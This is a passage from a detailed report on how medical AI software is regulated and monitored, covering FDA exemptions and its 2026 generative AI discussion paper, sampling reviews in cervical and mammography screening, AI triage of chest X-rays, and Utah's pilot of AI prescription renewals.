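The guidance is also less strict about urgent decisions, though by how much is less clear. The FDA removed "time-critical decision making" from the features that make software fail the third criterion, according to the National Law Review. Yet Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* still tells companies to expect device oversight if their software issues time-critical directives. The fourth criterion probably explains this, because a doctor with 30 seconds to act cannot review much of the reasoning. Similarly, in an example from Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*,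 software that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and laboratory results can be exempt, but software that predicts an imminent event is a device.

### What sampling does to the exemption

Congress exempted this software on the assumption that a clinician would be there to judge each recommendation. But the law requires only that the clinician be able to review the basis for a recommendation, so the software keeps its exemption even if a pharmacist approves an order in four seconds.

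Suppose a hospital uses exempt software that recommends antibiotic doses, and a pharmacist approves each one. The hospital then lets the software place the orders itself, and pharmacists check 10% of them afterwards. No professional receives a recommendation or reviews its basis for the other 90%, and even the checked orders have already taken effect by the time a pharmacist sees them. Because the software now acts on patients instead of advising a pharmacist, the original argument for leaving it unregulated no longer holds.

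The legal position depends on who made the change. If the vendor sells the software for unattended ordering, the software is unlikely to meet the third and fourth criteria and would probably need FDA authorization. If the hospital stopped reading the recommendations, the need for authorization is less certain, because the exemption depends on the software's intended use. An AI that renews prescriptions by itself, as in Utah's program, raises the same difficulty.

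In both cases, a vendor of exempt software may never have had to measure its error rate for a regulator, because a clinician was supposed to catch the errors. A hospital that removes the clinician therefore needs evidence the vendor may not have. It could ask the vendor in writing whether the intended use covers outputs nobody reviews, but it should still run its own test before relying on the answer.

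Scheduling and billing software generally falls outside device law because the same 2016 act separately excludes administrative support, including claims, appointment schedules and admissions. Insurance rules still govern some of these decisions. An AI agent that only finds free appointment slots is doing administrative work. If it also decides whether a patient with chest pain can wait two weeks, it is making a clinical judgment and can fall outside the exclusion, even if it is still called scheduling software.

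### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA has little experience regulating generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses it in a regulated way. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, describes a possible exception, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The two sources may disagree because the product uses a language model for the conversation but follows a fixed protocol, with a clinician supervising.

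On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper sets no policy. The FDA states on its page for the paper that the document is neither draft nor final guidance, and that it does not address whether the agency already has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

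The central idea is to rank each function on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, in four levels:

- information that does not direct anyone to act, such as a cardiovascular risk score
- information that directs action, such as urging someone to seek emergency care
- action under a clinician's supervision
- fully autonomous action

The second axis is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be, from limited to severe. In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics relays them, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks lower than autonomously starting a set of orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Advice on adjusting a patient's long-acting insulin ranks high even though it only provides information. The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower its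 ranking. It would also count unnecessary alarm as an error, since a chatbot that sends everyone to the emergency department also does harm.

The FDA might expect more evidence before sale for functions that rank higher. It compares the process to how medicine trains and assesses doctors. Developers would first run the finished product through standardized tests of safety, clinical skill and performance across different patients. They would then confirm the results using methods ranging from past patient records and silent running to a prospective trial. For agents, the tests would also cover whether the software detects when another tool has failed and whether it stops for a person before taking an irreversible action.

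Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies a large gap in the scheme. The FDA does not explain how positions on the two axes correspond to device classes I, II and III, or how much testing each position would require.

### Four hospital tasks on the two axes

These placements are rough judgments, not the FDA's:

| Task | How independently it acts | Consequence of a wrong output |
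|---|---|---|
| Show a doctor a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease | Information only | Moderate, and slow to appear |
| Tell a patient at home whether chest pain needs emergency care | Directs action | Severe |
| Draft an insulin order that a doctor must approve | Acts under supervision | Severe |
| Approve a routine laxative order with no pharmacist | Fully autonomous | Limited |

The laxative order is the most autonomous of the four and the best candidate for spot-checking. The chest pain advice involves no action, but it may be the most dangerous because the patient cannot check it and may have only minutes.

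The insulin order is the hardest task to place in the ranking because its position depends on how many of the software's drafts the hospital has doctors approve. If a doctor approves every draft, the software acts under supervision. If doctors approve only 10%, the other 90% count as autonomous action with severe consequences, even though the software is the same. A hospital should therefore reassess the task's position each time it reduces review.

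The two axes also leave out how often the software is wrong. Two products for insulin orders would have the same position on the grid even if one made a hundred times as many errors as the other. A product's position can suggest how low its error rate needs to be, but only reviews or a trial can show whether the product achieves it.

### Monitoring after release

The question most relevant to spot-checking is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a product if the manufacturer monitors it closely after release. The agency mentions that the manufacturer could repeat the original tests at intervals, watch for drift in performance, or have independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs.

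A manufacturer can sample outputs from many hospitals, so it can estimate the overall error rate more precisely than any single hospital could. If clinicians reviewed 300 outputs from each of 100 hospitals and found no errors, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the overall error rate at 1 in 10,000. The limit for any one hospital would still be 1%. A fault that arose only from the way one hospital records drug doses might not be apparent from the pooled figure, so the hospital would need its own sample as well.

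Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly favors trading studies before release for monitoring afterward. It argues that a study captures one version of a model in one group of patients, while monitoring continues as both change. That is true, but errors that monitoring finds late can harm patients, and Innolitics has a commercial interest because its customers would save money on studies. The trade looks reasonable for laxative orders but not for insulin, where errors are more dangerous.

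In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a device specialist at a law firm doubts that much will change soon. Lenz writes that the FDA has offered before to accept later data in place of earlier data, but has been reluctant to do so in practice. Lenz adds that some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, and it would want any AI that grades test results to be as independent as a human expert. Innolitics suggests having people label 1,000 reports, then using a model trained on those labels to judge the rest. But at a 1% error rate, 1,000 reports contain only ten errors. If the model caught nine of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%. The reviewers would need to label far more reports, or add known errors to the set, before anyone could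 trust the model when it finds no errors in a report.

A federal program is trying out this kind of supervision. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, which funds high-risk medical research, launched ADVOCATE in January 2026 to develop AI agents for people with cardiovascular disease. One agent would interact with patients and help manage their treatment, and a second would supervise the first. The program aims to obtain FDA authorization.

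A supervising agent is useful only to the extent that it fails on different cases from the first agent. If the first agent gets 1% of decisions wrong and the supervisor catches 80% of ordinary errors, 0.2% of decisions are wrong and uncaught. If half of the first agent's errors come from a blind spot that both models share, the supervisor misses all of those, and the uncaught error rate rises to 0.6%. Clinicians could check for a shared blind spot by reviewing a random sample of decisions that both agents had passed, or by planting errors.

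### Comments on the paper

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a society of regulatory specialists, counted more than 500 comments with competing advice.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, accepts the two axes but wants the FDA to use them only to manage risk and decide what evidence to expect. It opposes their use as an unofficial replacement for the device classes. It also asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two manufacturers could now place similar products differently. The insulin example shows that this complaint is fair.

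The Chamber's other main request is that the consequences axis reflect whether a qualified person reviews the output before it affects care. This is right in principle but calls for more caution, because the Brigham's prescribers were qualified and still missed most of the errors. A product should get credit for human review only in proportion to the measured share of errors that its reviewers catch.

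Organizations of hospitals and doctors mostly worried about who would be responsible for the tools. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. That is probably true before release, but afterwards the hospital holds the patient records and sees what happened, so neither side can do the monitoring alone. A contract could require the hospital to share reviewed cases and the vendor to report faults found elsewhere.

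Two weeks after the deadline, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) described a policy that the FDA still planned to develop. Developing it may take a long time. Covington notes that the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that key guidance followed only years later.

### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a significant change to a device. This is a problem for AI because developers retrain it often. The manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer needs no further submission for changes that stay within the plan and pass their tests. For example, the maker of a retinal test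 might plan to support a second camera and commit to testing it on a set number of patients first.

The FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, according to Covington, before Congress had explicitly authorized them. The plans give a hospital some assurance that an update met a standard set before the manufacturer saw the test results. But the manufacturer runs the tests, usually on other hospitals' patients, so an approved plan doesn't justify carrying over a count of clean reviews from before the update. A hospital should ask to see the plan's list of changes before buying, and ask for notice each time the manufacturer makes one.

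Many generative products run on a model that belongs to another company, which can change the model without the device's manufacturer planning for the change or even noticing it. The FDA asks in the discussion paper how manufacturers should detect and respond to such changes. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate the right to stay on a fixed version and to receive notice of updates, and has also proposed rerunning a standard set of cases every night.

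A hospital could do the same with its own cases. A language model may word the same answer differently each time, so staff should compare the decisions, such as the drug and dose. They should first run the cases repeatedly to learn how much the decisions vary by chance. If 2 of 500 decisions normally change from one night to the next and then 25 do, something has changed, whether or not the vendor has announced it. The hospital could return to full review that morning.

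### The Joint Commission's guidance for hospitals

None of these rules requires hospitals to do much monitoring of their AI. The closest thing to a national standard is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025), which the Joint Commission published with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance is voluntary. It covers exempt software as well as devices, so it applies to many tools that the FDA does not review.

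It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, to check that it works on local patients before relying on it, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. Hospitals should monitor a tool that influences decisions about patients more closely than one that handles paperwork. They should also watch for changes in performance after updates and have a way to report problems to the vendor.

The guidance leaves each hospital to set its own sample size, maximum error rate and trigger for returning to full review. A hospital could read 20 outputs a month or 2,000 and describe either as risk-based monitoring. Many hospitals measured the wrong things when evaluating their own doctors, so a written sample size for each group of decisions would be a useful addition.

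The Joint Commission's most valuable recommendation may be that hospitals confidentially report AI safety events to outside bodies, such as the patient safety organizations that already collect reports of medical errors. If an error affects 1 in 10,000 decisions, a hospital that makes 2,000 decisions a month will have two or three cases a year and may well catch none. A hundred such hospitals would have about 240 cases a year. Even if staff noticed and reported only one in ten, 24 similar reports about the same product would be enough to prompt an investigation.

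## Screening tests read by fewer people

A single hospital can seldom count rare errors. Screening programs can do so more easily because they test tens of thousands of people for the same disease and can find out later who had it. Nearly all the tests are normal, so experts spend most of their reading time confirming that nothing is wrong. Programs have tried to reduce this work by sampling, having software clear some tests, and using one reader instead of two.

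### The 10% rescreen of cervical smears

For a cervical smear, or Pap test, a clinician collects cells from the cervix. A cytotechnologist, a specialist in examining cells, then checks them under a microscope for cancer or changes that can lead to it. US law already requires a spot-check of this work. Under 42 CFR 493.1274, a supervisor must confirm every abnormal reading. A second qualified person must review at least 10% of the smears read as negative before the laboratory reports them. The laboratory can report the rest after a single reading.

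The laboratory must select the cases at random from its whole caseload, and the selection must include patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. The regulation sets no separate quota for these patients, and the laboratory identifies them from whatever information it has. A comment published by the Wadsworth Center (2015), New York State's public health laboratory, suggests criteria such as an earlier abnormal smear or HIV. The first reader should not know which slides will be rescreened, or they may read those slides more carefully than the rest.

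Because the rescreen is a random 10% check, it misses about 90% of errors even if the second reader is perfect, so it is more useful for comparing readers than for catching errors. Someone who reads 10,000 smears a year as negative will have about 1,000 of them rescreened. If 0.5% of those were misread, a perfect second reader would find about five errors, or about ten for a colleague with twice the error rate. But the worse reader would have fewer than ten in nearly half of all years, so one year's results may not separate the two. The regulation requires laboratories to compare each reader with the laboratory's overall figures. They must also reassess each reader's maximum workload at least every six months, and that maximum can never exceed 100 slides in 24 hours.

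Laboratories must also look backwards. When a patient has cancer or a high-grade abnormality, the laboratory must review all of her negative smears from the past five years that it still has. This finds far more errors per slide than random sampling. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, a review of studies from the 1990s and earlier, includes a state laboratory that tried both:

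| Negative smears that the state laboratory rescreened | Share found to be wrong |
|---|---|
| Random sample from one year | 0.7% |
| All smears from high-risk patients in one year | 1.5% |
| Smears from the five years before a diagnosis of serious disease | 13.6% |

The 0.7% figure is low because most women have normal smears. The laboratory estimated that it was missing 9% to 12% of the abnormal ones. The 13.6% figure is not an error rate for ordinary smears, because many of these women probably already had early disease, and a reviewer who knows about the later diagnosis may see an abnormality in cells that would otherwise have passed as normal.

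Rereading a slide can't find abnormal cells that the clinician's brush missed. This sampling error causes more false negatives than misreading does.

Quickly rechecking every negative slide may also work better than carefully rechecking a tenth of them. In *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control* (2008), rapid rescreening of all negative smears reduced false negatives and let managers evaluate individual staff, while the 10% rescreen produced no significant results.

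### Software that cleared smears without a human reader

In September 1995 the FDA approved AutoPap, a NeoPath machine that examined slides automatically. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, the original approval was for quality control, so at first the machine only rechecked smears that people had already read as negative.

NeoPath then asked to use AutoPap as the first reader, with some slides never going to a person. Citeline's *In Brief* reports that an FDA advisory panel rejected the request in September 1996 and that the company came back with new data on about 31,500 slides. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* says the supporting study covered more than 25,000 patients' slides at five laboratories. AutoPap was more accurate overall than standard practice at the time, with fewer false negatives and false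 positives.

The FDA approved this use on May 5, 1998. According to its approval statement, copied on the device database beudamed, laboratories may skip human review for up to 25% of slides. They must give at least 15% a second human review, and they may not use the system this way for high-risk patients.

The net saving was smaller than 25%. Suppose a laboratory receives 100,000 eligible smears a year, of which 95,000 are negative. Under the ordinary rule, its staff do 100,000 first readings and 9,500 rescreens. With AutoPap they would do at least 75,000 first readings and 15,000 second reviews, saving at most 19,500 readings, or 18%. The laboratory could also direct its second reviews to the slides that the software ranked as most suspicious, where a second reader is more likely to find an abnormality.

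The approach survived, although cervical screening has partly moved away from smears. The medical device company BD now owns the system and still advertises the option to skip up to 25% of the lowest-risk slides. PAPNET, another automated smear reader approved in 1995, was withdrawn in 2009, according to FDA records. In 2014 the FDA approved a test for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancers, as a first-line screening test (FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* calls it the first of its kind). Laboratories can therefore screen many women without reading a smear. The FDA describes a newer AI product, Hologic's Genius system, as assisting people who review digital images of slides.

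### The Swedish mammography trial

European screening programs usually have two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers tested whether AI could identify the women for whom one radiologist was enough. They randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results.

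*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial in which a computer assigned each woman to one of two groups after her mammogram. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored the mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists first looked at the mammogram without the marks. They were told to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

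The trial had a safety check after about 80,000 women. The researchers could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, from the usual 5. The rate was 6.1 in the AI group and 5.1 in the other group. Radiologists did 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the other, or 44% fewer with AI. Lång and colleagues estimate that, at 50 readings an hour, this would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

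The software concentrated most of the cancers in a small group:

| AI score | Women | Radiologists per mammogram | Cancers found at screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 (1 in 5,077) |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 (1 in 212) |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 (1 in 14) |

The software failed to score another 306 women's mammograms, and those went through standard reading.

The final results also include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts:

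| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women without cancer who were correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

This is strong evidence that one radiologist with this software can replace two for most mammograms. It doesn't show that screening can do without a radiologist, because at least one person read every mammogram in the trial.

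### How the non-inferiority test works

An ordinary statistical test checks for a difference between two groups. Failing to find one does not show that the groups are equally safe, since a small trial can easily miss a large difference. A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the new method is not unacceptably worse than the old one. Before the trial, the researchers choose the largest worsening they would accept, called the margin. The new method passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference between the methods is better than that margin.

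The Swedish researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking into account the reading time that AI might save. The ratio of interval cancer rates in the two groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end would mean 18% more interval cancers, so the AI group stayed within the margin, but not by much.

The interval also includes 1, the value that indicates no difference. ecancer describes the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, but the difference between 82 and 93 could easily be due to chance. The same caution applies to the lower number of aggressive interval cancers in the AI group (43 compared with 59), which Gommers and colleagues report only descriptively.

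Whether a 20% margin is acceptable is a value judgment. At the upper end of the confidence interval, AI-supported reading would lead to about 32 more interval cancers and 92,000 fewer readings per 100,000 women screened, or roughly 2,900 fewer readings for each additional cancer. The best estimate is 21 fewer interval cancers with the same reduction in readings.

### Why later cancers are better evidence than agreement

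Comparing screening software with a radiologist cannot reveal the cancers that both miss, just as Mayo's simulation could not reveal wrong orders that both the pharmacist and the rules approved.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* shows how large this problem can be. The study ran software on 13,896 mammograms, deliberately including many from women with cancer. The software gave a score of 7 or below to only 26 (2.7%) of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to 109 (36%) of the 305 interval cancers, which were diagnosed between screenings. A program that cleared every mammogram scoring up to 7 and was checked only against the radiologists' findings would appear to miss fewer than 3% of cancers, because the check would leave out the interval cancers.

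Those 109 cancers can't all be attributed to the software, because the radiologists had cleared the same women, and some of the tumors may have been invisible at screening or grown afterward. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which about 20% to 30% of interval cancers had highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. Screening will always miss some cancers, so a program needs a comparison group to tell whether removing a reader made screening worse.

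Interval cancers are also a better measure than the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%, because finding a harmless cancer at screening raises sensitivity without reducing the number of interval cancers. In the Swedish trial, the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 or so may be cancers that the next screening would have found, and earlier detection could help those women. Others may never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found 60 in situ cancers in the AI group and 38 in the other group. In situ cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue.

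### Mammograms with no human reader

An obvious next step would be to have nobody read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 7. Based on the Swedish figures, radiologists would have done about 30,000 fewer of their remaining 46,000 readings and found six fewer of the 244 cancers.

Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports on a trial of such a strategy with 31,301 women in Spain. The AI excluded about two-thirds of mammograms from human reading, and radiologists read the rest with AI support. This approach detected 15% more cancers, but more women were called back for further tests.

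The higher detection rate is encouraging, but it describes the program as a whole. Suppose ordinary reading would find 100 cancers, 95 of them in the third of mammograms that radiologists still read. If AI support raises that 95 to 115, the program's detection rate rises by 15% even though it misses all five cancers in the unread mammograms. To learn how many cancers were in the unread mammograms, the researchers need to follow those women until any disease appears, ideally alongside a group whose mammograms were all read.

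A Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD tested software as the only reader. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), which met the study's standard for non-inferiority. One radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many as two radiologists. These are also detection rates, so they don't measure how many cancers appeared after screening.

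If no person reads a mammogram, the program also loses information that is not in the image. The Swedish program sometimes calls a woman back because she reports a lump and the radiologist cannot safely consider her mammogram normal. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, self-reported symptoms accounted for 114 of the 440 callbacks. A program that leaves low-risk mammograms unread would need to refer every woman who reports a symptom to a person, whatever her score.

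### Reporting normal chest X-rays automatically

Chest X-rays offer a smaller saving in work, because fewer of them are normal. Hospital patients usually have a chest X-ray because they are already ill or a doctor suspects something. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, a study at several centers, 29% of the films were normal. Software could identify about half of these while remaining very sensitive to urgent and critical findings. Radiologists would then have about 15% fewer chest films to read, in line with earlier estimates of 8% to 17%. The time saved is probably less than 15%, because normal films tend to be quick to read.

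The share of films the software can clear depends heavily on the threshold: a stricter one clears fewer films but misses less disease. It also depends on the definition of "normal". A healed rib fracture or a slightly enlarged heart may not matter to the doctor, but if the hospital counts films that show one as abnormal, the software can clear far fewer films overall.

Radiologists miss findings too, and their error rate is the right comparison. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a study at two hospitals that used AI to compare 25,104 chest X-rays with the radiologists' reports. The software flagged 5,289 disagreements. An outside radiologist considered 47 of them clinically relevant missed findings, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35. Of these, 25 were lung nodules (which can be early cancers), six were collapsed lungs, and four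 were areas of lung filled with fluid or other material.

This gives a miss rate of about 0.14%, or 1 in 717 films. The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers examined only films on which the software disagreed with the report. If software that cleared films by itself had the same miss rate, a hospital that left 15,000 films a year unread would miss about 21 relevant findings a year. A radiologist would also have missed some of them.

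Neither study left films unread in real care, so neither shows what would happen to patients whose films went unread. Measuring that would be harder than in breast screening, because a chest X-ray can show many diseases, which become apparent at different times. A patient with a collapsed lung may be back within days, while a missed nodule may take years to become an obvious cancer. A hospital could track outcomes for patients whose films the software cleared, such as emergency visits within a week, abnormal chest scans within three months and lung cancer within two years. It should then compare them with outcomes for similar patients whose films a radiologist read.

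The safest first trial would keep emergency patients' films in the ordinary queue and randomize only the other films that the software classifies as normal, sending half of them to a radiologist as usual.

### What a hospital can copy from these programs

In AutoPap and the Spanish trial, the software removes human review only from cases it scores as low risk. A false alarm goes to a person who can correct it, so the dangerous errors are among the cleared cases. If the screening program keeps a list of the cleared patients, it can check later whether they developed the disease. Doctors usually make that later diagnosis without looking at the AI score, so it doesn't depend on how attentively a reviewer checked the software.

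Follow-up also suits rare disease much better than spot-checking, because it covers every woman. A random 5% of the Swedish mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 would probably have included none of the six cancers that radiologists found in that whole group.

Even so, most hospitals screen too few people to measure a change in interval cancers on their own. At the rate in the Swedish trial's comparison group, a hospital that screens 10,000 women a year would expect about 18 interval cancers from each year's screening. A 20% rise would add three or four, which is well within ordinary variation. Hospitals would need to pool their results, as they would to measure harm from medication warnings.

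Hospitals also need to find the diagnoses. The Swedish researchers could match women to a regional cancer registry, but a US hospital may never hear that a former patient was diagnosed elsewhere. A program that counts only the cancers diagnosed at its own clinics will look safer than it is.

### Changes in sites, scanners and software

Software that works in one screening program may sort patients differently in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, then on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without affecting care. The scores on the new cases had shifted enough that the researchers had to reset the threshold.

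A shift like this is dangerous when no person reviews the low-scoring images. If images from a new scanner score slightly lower for everyone, more women fall below the threshold, including some with cancer. The Swedish trial used one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists reading at a single center, so its results may not fully apply to hospitals that differ in any of these ways. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to introduce AI-supported reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

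Updates bring a similar problem, and agreement with radiologists can make them look better than they are. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version of Transpara used in the Swedish trial with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but its share of interval cancers was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% before. These results give no sign that the update made the software better at finding cancers that radiologists miss.

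Two years of follow-up is too slow to catch a bad software update. A program that screens 100,000 women a year and leaves two-thirds of their mammograms unread would clear about 134,000 women before the first of them had completed follow-up. It also needs faster signals, such as the share of cases the software clears. If the software normally clears 67% of 2,000 mammograms a week and the figure jumps to 72% after a scanner is replaced, chance is very unlikely to explain the change, and the program could return every mammogram to human reading that week. The Swedish researchers also watched the callback rate, because a fall below its usual 2.1% could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers.

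Researchers can test an update on old images with known outcomes before it goes live. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run new versions on them and compare the scores with the cancers that later appeared. This resembles a laboratory's control sample, but it can't show how radiologists will react to the new scores or how the software will handle images from a scanner that did not exist during the trial.

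Hospitals could also adopt the five-year review used in cervical screening. Whenever a patient develops a disease that the software had ruled out, a radiologist would read the earlier image. It would be mixed with images from patients who stayed healthy, so that the radiologist would not know which patient was later diagnosed. If several missed cancers came from the same scanner or looked alike, the hospital could send similar cases back to a human reader without waiting for the overall miss rate to rise.

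## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals is an outpatient service that patients use from home, not a hospital system, but it is useful here because the state published a signed plan for moving from full review to sampling, along with some early results. Unlike a cancer missed by screening, which usually comes to light later, a bad renewal may go unnoticed because the patient was already ill and already taking the drug. The pilot therefore depends mostly on physicians' opinions of the software's decisions.

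Utah's pilot aims to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, but physicians were still approving every renewal in August 2026. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) nevertheless describes Utah as the first US state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions on its own.

### The state's waiver

Utah normally lets only licensed clinicians authorize a prescription renewal. On October 23 and 24, 2025, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which tests AI under relaxed rules, signed an agreement with the state's Division of Professional Licensing and the company Doctronic that makes an exception. Under the agreement, published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, the Division will not enforce the licensing rules against Doctronic's software for 12 months, as long as the company follows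 its plan.

A physician's name still appears on each prescription, but the Division also agreed not to discipline a physician who is only the named prescriber and has no contact with the patient. That is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which describes the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians as unchanged.

Harmed patients can still sue. But state officials noted in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. They proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot.

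### What the software may renew

The software can renew a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply of a drug that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs were originally eligible. They include vitamins, melatonin, cholesterol drugs, antidepressants, birth control pills and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, so a mistake could be trivial or fatal, depending on the drug.

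A request goes through five steps:

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the patient.
3. The software checks Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician.
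4. The software asks the patient about the drug and their health.
5. It sends the renewal to a pharmacy or escalates the case to a physician.

The software asks patients how and why they take the drug, whether it works and whether it causes side effects. It also asks about other drugs and supplements, allergies, new symptoms, recent illness and any laboratory tests the drug requires. It should escalate cases that are complex, fall outside treatment guidelines or contain conflicting information. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can send it back to a Doctronic physician.

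Most of this information comes from the patient, so the software can miss problems the patient doesn't know about. For example, someone whose kidneys have begun to fail may feel well and honestly report no symptoms.

Doctronic's proposal offered little evidence about renewals. It cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still suitable. Both of the company's founders also co-wrote the study.

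### The three phases

| Phase | Cases | Physician review in the signed plan |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes to a pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review |

Patients face the largest new risk at the start of phase two, when a wrong renewal can first reach them. The later review protects them more if it happens quickly. A physician who spots a mistake within two days can keep the patient from taking most of a 90-day supply, but the agreement sets no deadline for the review.

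Published accounts differ on what the number 250 refers to. In the signed plan, it is a number of patients. In its list of later changes, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the original test as 250 prescriptions in total and replaces it with a stricter one. Each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group and with the Office's approval. Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's note, gives 250 renewals per drug class, which matches the current rule but not the signed plan.

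The new rule is a clear improvement. Under the old one, physicians would have checked 250 prescriptions across about 190 drugs, an average of little more than one per drug. The original drug list has at least nine classes. If the new groups match them, physicians will check 250 prescriptions for each group, or at least 2,250 in total, before the last group leaves phase one.

The groups may still be too broad. The cardiovascular class includes both cholesterol drugs and furosemide, a diuretic that can cause dangerous changes in the body's salts. The whole class could advance after 240 renewals of cholesterol drugs and ten of everything else. Counting prescriptions rather than patients also lets one patient count several times. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s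 AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

Accounts of phase two also conflict. Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic would check 10% of cases in that phase, and HLTH (2026) reported much the same in January. But the signed plan calls for reviewing every decision for the next 1,000 patients, and the state's list of changes does not include a cut to 10%. The signed plan is the better guide, and the 10% figure may come from phase three. The state has not made clear whether the 1,000-patient count now also applies to each drug group separately.

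The difference matters, because the upper limit on the error rate is ten times lower after 1,000 clean reviews than after 100.

### Pass marks and the return to full review

The agreement requires Doctronic to measure, among other things, how often the software approves a request, how often physicians agree with the software, and how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. But neither the agreement nor the state's list of changes sets a required level for any of these.

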